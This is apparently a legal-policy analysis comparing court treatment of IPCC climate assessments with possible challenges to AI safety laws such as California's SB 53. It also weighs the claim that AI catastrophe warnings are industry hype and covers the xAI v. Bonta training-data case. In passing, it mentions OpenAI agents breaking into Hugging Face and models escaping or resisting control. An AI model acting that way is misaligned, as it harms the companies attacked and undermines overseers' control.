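Courts have little experience with AI assessments, but they have used climate assessments for almost two decades. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies founded in 1988, reviews published climate research and reports how sure its authors are of each main finding. A state that wants a judge to trust an assessment full of admitted uncertainty would naturally cite the climate cases, but they offer limited support because the losing side in most of them accepted the basic science.

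### How the IPCC writes a report

The IPCC assesses existing studies and does no research of its own. Governments and other organisations nominate scientists, and the panel chooses a team of authors for each topic. Outside experts comment on a first draft, and experts and governments comment on a second. The authors reply in writing to every comment, and the panel later publishes the replies, according to the IPCC (2024). For the 2021 report on the physical science, 234 authors received about 78,000 comments. Each chapter also has two to four review editors, who write none of it. The IPCC expects them to ensure that "genuine controversies are reflected adequately".

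Governments then approve a Summary for Policymakers line by line, in a meeting with the authors. They decide by consensus, so a few governments can hold up a sentence. They give the full report a weaker endorsement, "acceptance", which under the IPCC's *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval and Publication* means that they have not agreed on it line by line. *Politics of Approval*, a critical study, calls the approval session governments' last opportunity to "contain, control or elevate" the meaning of what the scientists wrote. This bargaining can weaken a summary, but a government that has approved a sentence will find it hard to tell a court that the sentence is wrong.

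*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Yohe, Zwiers and colleagues, 2010) sets out two scales for describing uncertainty. One ranks confidence from very low to very high, depending on the quality of the evidence and how far it agrees. The other ties words to probabilities, and IPCC authors use it when they can quantify the uncertainty.

| Term | Probability |
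|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

In 2001 the IPCC thought it "likely" that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming. It raised that to "very likely" in 2007, and in 2021 it called human influence on warming "unequivocal". Many of its other findings are much less certain. Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues (2019) counted the qualifiers in the IPCC's 2013 report on the physical science and found that the average level of confidence was only medium. They considered the tone "remarkably conservative".

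### Massachusetts v. EPA: uncertainty as a reason to wait

The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate any pollutant from new cars that it judges to contribute to air pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". In 1999 a group of private organisations asked EPA to regulate greenhouse gases under this provision. EPA refused in 2003, partly because nobody had unequivocally established that the gases were causing the rise in temperatures. Massachusetts and other states joined the organisations in suing EPA.

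Massachusetts and its fellow petitioners won by five votes to four against the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). Justice Stevens's majority opinion mentioned the IPCC's early reports as part of the history, including the 1995 conclusion that the evidence suggested a "discernible human influence" on the climate. For the state of the science, he relied more on a 2001 National Research Council report that EPA had cited. EPA did not dispute that human emissions contributed to warming.

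Stevens held that EPA could not refuse to act merely because parts of the science were uncertain. If the uncertainty was "so profound" that the agency could not form a reasoned judgment, it had to say so. Otherwise it had to decide whether the gases endangered the public, a question the Court did not decide itself.

Before reaching that question, Stevens had to decide whether Massachusetts had suffered an injury that entitled it to sue. The state owned coastal land, and according to uncontested affidavits, warming had already raised sea levels by 10 to 20 centimetres during the 20th century. In a footnote, Stevens approved of an earlier ruling that the more drastic an injury, the smaller the increase in its probability needed to sue. Supporters of AI laws make a similar argument about unlikely disasters, though Stevens was discussing only who may sue.

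Chief Justice Roberts, dissenting, argued that the forecast of future flooding relied on a series of estimates stretching over a century and so could not show an imminent injury. One of the state's experts predicted that the sea would rise by 20 to 70 centimetres by 2100, but the model used to work out which land would flood had errors of up to 70 centimetres. Roberts's objection would apply more strongly to an AI forecast that multiplies guesses about what a future model can do, whether it will escape control and how much damage it will cause.

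In a separate dissent, Justice Scalia (2007) objected that the majority had reduced the acceptable reasons for delay to "a single one", profound scientific uncertainty. He thought EPA had given that reason anyway by quoting the National Research Council at length on the gaps in knowledge. The majority quoted the same assessment for the opposite purpose.

### Coalition for Responsible Regulation: relying on outside assessments

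In December 2009 EPA made the "endangerment finding" that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. The agency relied heavily on assessments by the IPCC, the National Research Council and a U.S. government research programme, and it adopted the IPCC's view that human emissions were "very likely" the main cause of recent warming. States and industry groups sued, and this time they contested the evidence.

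In 2012, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears most challenges to national environmental rules, ruled unanimously for EPA in *Coalition for Responsible Regulation v. EPA*. The challengers argued that the agency had delegated its judgment to the IPCC and the other bodies, which the court called "little more than a semantic trick". EPA had examined how the assessments were made, what they contained and how much scientific agreement they represented, and used them as evidence for its own decision. The judges added that EPA need not "re-prove the existence of the atom" whenever it faces a scientific question.

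This ruling is the most useful American precedent for a legislature that wants to cite an AI assessment, but it depended on EPA having done more than cite one. A legislature could follow EPA's example by holding a hearing on how the International AI Safety Report is written and who disagrees with it.

The challengers also argued that the science was too uncertain. The D.C. Circuit had rejected a similar argument in a 1976 case about lead in petrol, holding that a precautionary health law does not require step-by-step proof of cause and effect. It applied the same rule to greenhouse gases. Texas objected that EPA had not quantified the danger or said how much warming would be too much. The court answered that the statute required no such threshold, because a serious enough harm can justify action at a lower probability.

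The challengers had also found mistakes in the IPCC's 2007 report, which overstated how much of the Netherlands lies below sea level and how fast Himalayan glaciers were retreating. The court was not persuaded, because EPA had relied on neither statement and the report drew on about 18,000 peer-reviewed studies. An error in an AI assessment would probably also do little damage to a law if the legislature had not relied on the mistaken statement.

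EPA had a large advantage in this case because the court said it gives "an extreme degree of deference" to an agency evaluating scientific data within its expertise. The Supreme Court later reviewed the part of the decision on power plants and factories but refused to reconsider the endangerment finding.

### Held v. Montana: a trial with little opposition

A Montana court heard climate evidence at a full trial in June 2023. Sixteen young people had challenged a state law that barred agencies from considering greenhouse gas emissions when they reviewed projects such as coal mines. The plaintiffs argued that the law violated their right to a "clean and healthful environment" under Montana's constitution.

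The plaintiffs' witnesses included Steven Running, an ecologist who had been a lead author on the IPCC's 2007 report. The evidence covered the established link between fossil fuels and warming, and local effects such as wildfire smoke and shrinking glaciers. Montana had planned to call the climatologist Judith Curry, a critic of mainstream climate assessments, but did not. Its main expert at trial was an economist, whose testimony the judge found unpersuasive.

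The judge applied strict scrutiny and struck down the law in August 2023. The Montana Supreme Court affirmed in December 2024, by six votes to one, and noted that nobody had disputed the evidence of harm. The case shows that climate findings can satisfy a demanding court, but the state barely challenged them. The state also bore the burden of justifying its law, because the plaintiffs claimed a constitutional right. In a suit over SB 53, the developer would claim the right, and the state would need the science to justify interfering with it.

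### Courts abroad

The IPCC has had more direct influence on European courts. In *Urgenda*, the Dutch Supreme Court ordered the government in December 2019 to cut national emissions by at least 25 percent from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. That figure came from the IPCC's 2007 report, which said that developed countries would need to cut emissions by 25 to 40 percent by then to have a reasonable chance of keeping warming below 2°C.

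The Dutch government accepted that climate change was dangerous but argued that the range applied to developed countries as a group, did not bind any one of them and left out other ways of meeting the goal. The court replied that there was wide international agreement on the range, that the Netherlands had earlier planned a 30 percent cut, and that the government had not justified doing less. It based the duty to act on the rights to life and to private and family life in the European Convention on Human Rights.

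The Dutch court gave great weight to the 25 to 40 percent range, one of the IPCC's less purely scientific statements. The range appeared in a chapter and a technical summary of the IPCC report, so governments had accepted it without approving it line by line. It was also partly a judgment about how rich and poor countries should share the work of cutting emissions.

In April 2024, the European Court of Human Rights drew on IPCC findings in *KlimaSeniorinnen*, a case in which an association of older Swiss women argued that their government's weak climate policy exposed them to dangerous heat. The findings, which Switzerland did not dispute, covered deaths from heat and the benefits of limiting warming to 1.5°C. The court ruled by 16 votes to one that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life, partly because it had not set a national carbon budget, a limit on its total future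 emissions.

The court used probabilities directly in its reasoning. It cited an estimate that Switzerland could emit another 440 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020 if the world was to have a 67 percent chance of staying within 1.5°C of warming, or 340 million tonnes for an 83 percent chance. Under its existing plans, Switzerland would use up the larger budget by about 2034. No AI assessment could support a similar calculation.

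In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave a unanimous advisory opinion on what international law requires of states on climate change. Its judges had met IPCC scientists before the hearings, and participating countries agreed that the IPCC's reports were the best available science on the causes and consequences of climate change. The court relied on those reports to find that human activity causes warming and that 2°C of warming is more dangerous than 1.5°C. It concluded that states must take strict care to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that a state that fails to do so may owe reparations. The opinion is not binding, and it left the question of what caused any particular country's losses to later cases.

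### The reversal in the United States

The Trump administration has since repealed the endangerment finding that the D.C. Circuit upheld. It first tried to challenge the science with a July 2025 Energy Department report, in which a "Climate Working Group" of five scientists, including Curry, questioned how serious global warming is. Energy Secretary Chris Wright picked the five shortly after the White House dismissed more than 400 scientists working on the next national climate assessment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026).

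Two environmental organizations sued over how the Energy Department had assembled the group. On January 30, 2026, a federal judge in Massachusetts ruled that the department had broken a 1972 law that requires advisory committees to have balanced membership and open meetings. According to the Climate Litigation Database, he found that the government had remedied the lack of information by releasing the group's records. He also dismissed the EPA from the case because there was no persuasive evidence that it had broken the law.

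When EPA proposed the repeal, it cited a draft of the working group's report. It dropped the report from the final rule, *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), "in light of concerns raised by some commenters". EPA still had "concerns" about the 2009 scientific analysis but made no new scientific finding. In the rule, it called the repeal "a matter of statutory interpretation", according to E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA’s big climate rollback*.

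EPA now reads the Clean Air Act as covering only pollution that does harm through local or regional exposure. It also argues that Congress must clearly authorise a policy with such large economic effects. Separately, it calls the vehicle standards futile, estimating that eliminating all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles would make the world only 0.037°C cooler in 2100. EPA assumed for this purpose that the climate models were valid, so it used mainstream methods to argue against regulation.

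A developer could challenge an AI law in the same way, by accepting the worst forecasts and arguing that publishing a safety plan would barely reduce the risk. The Supreme Court showed some sympathy for partial measures in *Massachusetts*, saying that agencies and legislatures do not usually solve massive problems all at once. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026) explains that EPA also insists it must consider the cost and effectiveness of regulation before it finds a danger. The D.C. Circuit rejected that view in 2012, reasoning that the effects of a remedy have no bearing on whether the danger exists.

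Seventeen health and environmental groups challenged the repeal on February 18, 2026, and states including Massachusetts and California followed in March. In April, 24 attorneys general and a separate group of organisations asked EPA to reconsider, saying it had relied on technical analyses done after public comment closed, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. On October 5, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the repeal while the case continues and gave the parties 30 days to propose a format for their briefs (Climate Litigation Database, *American Public Health Association v. EPA*, 2026). The case was still pending on November 19 (Jones, *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*, 2026).

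The repeal leaves the 2012 ruling on outside assessments intact for now, because EPA did not ask anyone to reject the IPCC's findings. But it also shows that a government can repeal a rule backed by a strong assessment by saying it lacks the power to make such rules. State legislatures face less of this risk, since they do not need Congress's permission to pass safety laws.

### What carries over to AI

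The comparison between AI and climate is weakest on evidence. By 2007 scientists had measured a century of warming and rising seas, and physicists had long understood why greenhouse gases trap heat. The D.C. Circuit cited that physical understanding, along with computer models and records of past climates. AI researchers have laboratory experiments and a few incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in, but no accepted theory that predicts when a model will resist control. A judge could follow the climate cases closely and still find the evidence on loss of control too weak.

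The gap is smaller for cyberattacks and biological weapons, where experts also disagree less. A forecast of worse cyberattacks, for example, extends an observed pattern, as forecasts of sea-level rise did.

The lack of calibrated probabilities in the AI assessments is a smaller problem. EPA won in 2012 without quantifying the overall danger, and the court expressly allowed it to weigh probability against severity. Probabilities matter more when a court has to set a target, as in *Urgenda* and *KlimaSeniorinnen*, which a judge reviewing a disclosure law does not have to do.

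AI assessors could still use the IPCC's confidence scale, which doesn't require probabilities. A judge would learn more from a statement of the strength of the evidence and the degree of agreement than from the 2026 AI report's references to what "some experts" think. Using the scale might also hurt the state, because a developer would certainly quote a phrase such as "low confidence".

The lack of government approval hardly weakens the precedent in an American court. Switzerland and the Netherlands found it harder to dispute the IPCC's reports because they had helped to endorse them. A government's approval would not bind an AI developer anyway, and the D.C. Circuit gave weight to how the assessments were made and how much agreement they reflected.

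More importantly, AI developers would probably dispute the danger. Except in the 2012 case, when courts relied on climate assessments, the opposing parties accepted the main findings or barely contested them. These cases show that judges will use an assessment to establish background facts, but they offer much less guidance on what a judge should do when qualified witnesses on the other side reject its conclusions.

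The legal questions also differ, since none of these climate cases required a court to decide whether a forecast justified a burden on speech. *Massachusetts* and *Coalition for Responsible Regulation* concerned a statute in which Congress had already told EPA to act on reasonably anticipated dangers, and the foreign courts were enforcing duties to protect people. If a disclosure law gets intermediate scrutiny, the D.C. Circuit's 2012 ruling remains useful, because *Turner* deference also draws on the way courts review agencies. It offers little help under strict scrutiny, because the D.C. Circuit presumed that EPA was right, while a state would have to overcome a presumption that its law is unconstitutional.

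The glyphosate case is a closer warning on that point, because California's cancer label failed even though it rested on an international body's assessment. But almost no other body agreed with that assessment, while national academies and governments around the world supported the IPCC's main conclusions. The AI assessments fall somewhere between the two. No rival international panel has contradicted them, but they report that experts disagree about the most serious risks.

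## The claim that catastrophe warnings are industry hype

Some of the loudest warnings about AI come from the companies that sell it, whereas in the fight over EPA's endangerment finding, the industries that would have paid for regulation disputed the danger. When Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, it told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Critics think companies have self-interested reasons for giving such warnings.

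The word "hype" covers several accusations. Some critics say that warnings of catastrophe advertise the product, and others say that they invite rules that keep out competitors. Some say the warnings distract people from harm that AI is already doing. Others call the danger speculative, whatever the speakers' motives. A court deciding whether a law is justified would care most about whether the danger is speculative, because a self-serving warning can still be right.

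### Fear as advertising

Andrew Ng, who helped start Google Brain and the education company Coursera, has argued for years that warnings of AI catastrophe serve as advertising. In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, he wrote that a few entrepreneurs had used their technology's supposed dangers to interest investors, since anything able to destroy the world "has to be worth a lot". The computer scientist Cal Newport calls the practice "doom trolling". In *Dear AI Companies*, he compares it to Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames.

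In *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) makes a broader objection, arguing that "artificial intelligence" was a marketing term from the start and has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. Ng would be unlikely to agree, because he thinks AI is powerful and wants more of it.

There is some evidence that fear and share prices can rise together. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued in The New York Times in December 2026 that AI labs profit from panics. A rumour had spread that unreleased AI research had broken RSA, the encryption behind much online banking. Anthropic said nothing until its paper came out that evening. Meanwhile, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for more regulation, and the company's shares jumped. But investors may have been excited about the research rather than the danger, and Parekh is inclined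 to disagree with Tufekci.

Anthropic's IPO filing is weaker evidence of advertising than it looks. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted nearly 70,000 words on risk in the filing, more than four times as many as in Meta's. Securities law punishes a company much more readily for leaving out a serious risk than for listing a remote one, so lawyers tend to list everything. The length of the list is therefore better explained by lawyers limiting liability than by advertising, and it does not show that Anthropic expects a catastrophe.

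The timing of the early warnings also counts against the charge. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2013 discussion in which Amodei debated the risk from superintelligence before he worked in technology. Sam Altman's warning about superhuman AI, which Senator Blumenthal quoted to him in 2023, dates from February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's founding. The two men did not invent the fear to sell a product, although they may have found it useful later.

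People with less commercial interest in AI are worried too. Alexander cites AI Impacts' 2024 survey, released in 2026, in which more than half of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, gave at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. In the 2023 survey, researchers in industry gave much the same answers as everyone else, though one would expect their answers to differ if company money were producing the worry.

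Some former employees gave up money to speak freely. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement clause when he left OpenAI in 2024, a decision that Alexander says could have cost him $2 million in equity. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested, and wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, where he worked before Anthropic.

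Alexander goes too far in calling the corporate explanations "clearly false". He lists Geoffrey Hinton among experts without ties to a big AI company, but Hinton worked at Google for a decade before resigning in 2023. He also lists Paul Christiano among those who left, although Christiano had announced his return to OpenAI a month earlier.

### Fear as a barrier to competitors

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. Sacks also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder,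 *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

Ng and Yann LeCun worry more about open models, which anyone can download and modify. In 2023 Ng said that some large companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source", according to Business Insider (2023). LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that autumn that if the fear campaigns succeeded, "a small number of companies will control AI". Some supporters of regulation share this concern. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, favours new rules but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design them.

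Altman supplied some of the best evidence for the claim in May 2023, when he asked senators to create an agency that would license the most capable models. Established companies can usually afford a licence more easily than newcomers. But two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". The companies' actions on particular bills are also hard to fit into a single plan.

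| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed in 2024) | Asked for amendments that softened it, then told the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs | Opposed it |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Endorsed it shortly before it passed | Asked the governor to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead |
| RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | A co-founder criticised an early version as too broad; the company supported the signed law | Supported the signed law but wanted a federal one |
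| Federal limits on state AI laws (2025) | Opposed a ten-year ban on state laws | Asked the White House for relief from state laws |

OpenAI opposed SB 1047, the strictest of the three state bills, which is strange if the company was warning of catastrophe to get strict laws. Meta and Google also opposed the bill.

Anthropic's record fits the charge better, because it supported state laws that also bind its rivals. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones, often by exempting companies below a certain size (Fortune (2026)). SB 53's revenue threshold supports him on this and makes Sacks's complaint about startups hard to accept. Still, Anthropic had published a safety framework since 2023, so a duty to publish one burdened it less than a rival that had none, which gave it a small advantage.

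Most of the AI industry's political money has gone toward opposing state AI rules. Leading the Future, a political group funded largely by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025. Its first target was Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. By February 2026, Meta had set aside about $65 million for state elections, while Anthropic had given $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's, but these sums suggest that most of the industry's big donors expected to gain from fewer state rules.

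Some people who take the danger seriously think Anthropic asks for too little. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* called Amodei's proposals timid and argued that the gap between them and his warnings makes the warnings easy to dismiss as hype. This criticism is hard to reconcile with Sacks's, because a company trying to shut out competitors would presumably ask for more than transparency.

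### Fear as a distraction

Sociologist Alex Hanna and Bender made the distraction charge in a 2023 article, urging readers in its title to focus on AI's real harms "over the end-of-humanity hype". A *Nature* editorial that year called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive, according to *Big bang, low bar*. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasts AI companies with tobacco companies. Tobacco companies responded to evidence against their product by sowing doubt, but in his account AI companies flood the debate with possible future risks.

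Ng disagrees with these critics about what people are being distracted from. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he argues that fears about data centres' environmental effects and AI's effects on jobs are also exaggerated. He reports that a large British study found the extinction message had "largely failed" to turn people against AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) similarly concluded that campaigns centred on existential risk had not produced sustained public mobilisation, and that nearer harms such as job losses worried people more. If they are right, warning about extinction is a poor way to distract the public.

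*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the idea in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about existential threats from AI. Others read about its immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated the different risks.

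The existential stories made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants rated as more likely than existential ones whatever they had read. In the second experiment, people who read the existential stories did rate the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and the effect did not appear in the third and largest experiment.

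This is good evidence against a simple version of the charge, that reading about extinction makes a person care less about bias or deepfakes. But a short experiment on individuals cannot show how legislatures divide their limited time or how funders divide their limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about funding and regulatory attention.

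California's 2025 session offers a little evidence on whether catastrophe warnings distract legislatures from other harms. Besides SB 53, lawmakers passed a law on companion chatbots and another bill, AB 1064, to restrict children's access to them. The trade group TechNet, which opposed SB 53 unless amended, fought AB 1064 directly, buying advertisements that warned the bill would "slam the brakes" on innovation, according to *AI #138 Part 2*. The governor vetoed AB 1064.

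Even if the charge is true, it is mainly a complaint about the legislature's priorities. A court would not strike down SB 53 on the ground that the legislature should have worked on deepfakes instead.

### Speculation, whatever the motive

Ng told a Senate forum in December 2023 that the chance of AI causing human extinction was about one in 10 million over a century. In September 2026 he called such warnings "much more science fiction than science" (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*). Like Hinton's, his estimate is only as good as the reasoning behind it. It also concerns only extinction, not the smaller disasters that SB 53 covers.

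In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet and object to treating it as "akin to a separate species". They reject the picture of a highly autonomous superintelligence that underlies both the utopian and the catastrophic forecasts, though they do not deny that AI will have large effects.

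In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in November. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed at which people and organisations change will set the pace of its effects. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and plan to measure progress towards it. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents produced.

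In their view, many AI chief executives and some of the industry's harshest critics both wrongly assume that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle in society. This disagreement is about how the world works, and it would matter just as much if everyone involved were sincere.

A developer might want to call one of these authors to testify against SB 53, but the testimony could easily help the state. Kapoor and colleagues want evidence about AI's progress and effects, and a range of defences against its risks. Bommasani was also a lead writer of the California report that the law's findings cite. Pairing the author with Bender would also be awkward, because Bender doubts that "AI" names a single technology.

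### What sceptics stand to gain

Many sceptics also have money at stake. LeCun worked for Meta, which released its models openly and opposed SB 1047. He now runs an AI company that Alexander values at $3 billion. Sacks is a technology investor. Ng runs a fund that builds AI startups, and *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* supports federal preemption of state laws that limit AI development. Nvidia, whose chips run most AI models, has started an alliance to argue for unregulated use of open models, according to *Why Nvidia and Microsoft hate Anthropic*.

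Academics and campaigners have interests too, though smaller ones. Bender and Hanna wrote a book attacking AI hype, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote another, and the November essay by Kapoor and colleagues announced their new research organisation. Groups that warn about catastrophe also need donors. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety backed SB 1047, had co-founded a company that tests AI systems for security, and he gave up his stake after critics complained of a conflict of interest.

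Ignoring everyone with a stake in the outcome would leave few witnesses on either side. Ng discloses his own support for open source and argues that a policy's merits matter more than its supporters' motives (The Batch), though he has not always followed this advice.

### How courts treat bias

Courts seldom exclude a witness for being biased. In *United States v. Abel* (1984), a defence witness in a bank robbery case belonged to the same secret prison gang as the defendant, and its members had sworn to lie for one another. The witness could still testify, but the Supreme Court let the jury hear about the gang when deciding how much to believe him. Lawyers say that bias goes to the weight of evidence, not its admissibility. *Turner II*, in which the Court accepted corroborated testimony from interested broadcasters, fits this approach. So a developer could use the hype charge to argue that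 a judge should give a company's warning little weight, but probably not to have it struck from the record.

The law also gives more weight to statements that harm the speaker's own interests. Courts normally exclude hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true. One exception covers a statement by someone unavailable to testify, if it was so damaging to their interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if it were true.

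*Williamson v. United States* (1994) limits this exception to the parts of a confession that incriminate the speaker, so a court must separate those parts from the rest. Police found 19 kilograms of cocaine in Reginald Harris's rental car. Harris admitted knowing about the drugs but said they belonged to Fredel Williamson, then refused to testify. Justice O'Connor wrote that reasonable people "tend not to make self-inculpatory statements unless they believe them to be true", but she thought this gave no reason to trust the parts of a confession that blame somebody else.

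### Which way an executive's warning cuts

A chief executive's warning usually contains both statements that could hurt the company and statements that promote it. When Amodei says that AI could cause a catastrophe, he may frighten customers and invite regulation. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's founders told investors they started the company partly to help the world avoid AI's dangers, a statement that promotes the company. A judge who followed O'Connor's reasoning would not treat the second statement as credible just because the first one was.

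Specific admissions are more credible than general warnings. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Anthropic's Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon and said the company had no plan yet. It is hard to see how that helped a company about seven weeks from filing to sell shares. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards to keep its AI from helping with biological weapons are also persuasive evidence against the hype claim, because they cost money.

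Even a statement against the speaker's own interest mainly shows that the speaker believes it. The hearsay exception for such statements works well for facts that people know about themselves, such as whether they owe a debt or carried drugs. Coxon knows what he saw at Anthropic but not whether AI will kill everyone by 2030, and giving up his shares did not make him better at predicting that.

### Calling the danger speculative in court

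If Anthropic changed course and sued to block an AI law, arguing that the danger was speculative, the state could quote the company's earlier filing and Amodei's speeches. It could probably also use Hubinger's post, because a statement an employee makes about his job while he still has it can count as the employer's own. Coxon's post would be harder to use this way because he was leaving when he wrote it.

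None of this would legally prevent Anthropic from making the argument. Courts sometimes stop a party from contradicting itself, but under *New Hampshire v. Maine* (2001) they usually ask whether the party persuaded an earlier court to accept the opposite position. A statement to investors does not meet that test. Anthropic could also say that it had listed things that "could" happen, or that it was talking about future models.

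A company that has warned of catastrophe would struggle to explain in court why it now calls the danger speculative, but a good lawyer would probably avoid the problem. The company could accept that the danger was serious and argue that the law did little about it or burdened too much speech. A trade association could also bring the suit, as NetChoice did in the social media cases, and a court would not automatically attribute one member's warnings to the association. A company that has always played down the danger could most easily call it speculative, though the state could also point to that company's financial interest.

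### What the charge does to a legislative record

A legislature that relied mainly on chief executives' speeches would have a weak legislative record. Someone challenging the law could point to Altman's reversal on licensing, or to Anthropic's small advantage under SB 53, and ask why legislators did not look for confirmation. Justice Thomas showed in *Skrmetti* that at least one Supreme Court justice is receptive to arguments about experts' motives.

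The charge of industry hype would not discredit the international assessments, which companies commented on but did not control, or the surveys of researchers. It would not discredit METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in either, since OpenAI had no obvious reason to want its agents caught breaking into another company. The charge is a stronger objection to tests of what new models can do. Because developers largely control those tests, as the UN panel found, an outsider often cannot tell whether a company has exaggerated or understated a danger.

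How much the charge of hype hurts the state depends on the law. Under a licensing law such as the MONITOR Act, a company's exaggerated warning could help keep a competitor's model off the market, so a court would have good reason to ask who supplied the evidence. Under a disclosure law, the charge partly helps the state, because a legislator who thought the warnings were marketing could vote for published risk assessments, or for outside audits like those in Illinois, to find out whether that was true.

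## Applying the legal tests to a divided record on AI risk

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether the evidence of catastrophic AI risk is strong enough to justify a law. The closest case is *xAI v. Bonta*, a challenge to a different California AI law, but neither side has had to argue about catastrophic risk in that case.

### xAI v. Bonta

AB 2013, which California enacted in September 2024, requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of the data used to train any generative AI system they offer to Californians. The summary must cover 12 topics, including who owns the data, whether it contains personal information or copyrighted material, and when the developer collected it. The law has no size threshold and sets no penalties of its own. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that a legislative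 analysis expected the state to enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law, a general California statute on business practices.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. It argued that California was compelling it to speak, taking its trade secrets, and enforcing a law too vague to follow.

On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal trial court in Los Angeles refused to block AB 2013 while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* reproduces much of his reasoning. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help customers compare models. He was also inclined to call them factual and uncontroversial, which would have satisfied *Zauderer*. But because the Supreme Court has rarely used that test outside misleading advertising,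 he applied *Central Hudson* instead.

Bernal wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no customer could learn anything useful from the summaries. He left open whether the law required more than necessary, and found that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning but not a likelihood. The record was too thin for him to go further. He also criticized the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

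Bernal's treatment of the legislative record could matter in a case about SB 53. xAI quoted a passage about biased data to show that California's real aim was to influence the output of xAI's models. Bernal replied that the passage came from a labour federation that supported the bill, not from a legislator or the statute. By the same reasoning, a letter in SB 53's file warning of extinction would not prove that the state wanted to suppress developers' views.

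xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*), and asked for strict scrutiny. California replied that the law regulates "classic commercial speech", as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reported. The experts who have joined the case are interested in transparency rather than extinction. A group of AI researchers told the court that nobody can meaningfully assess a model without basic information about its training data (MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026)). In a brief for itself and 28 scholars and civil society groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) compared the summary to an ingredient label and asked for *Zauderer*.

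The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on November 18. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by November 28, according to Popular AI, and AB 2013 remains in force. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could endanger the disclosure duties in SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law. A win for California would help those laws less than a loss would hurt them, because AB 2013 requires developers to disclose only what they have already done, while SB 53 also requires disclosures about what a model might do.

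### A climate ruling about predictions

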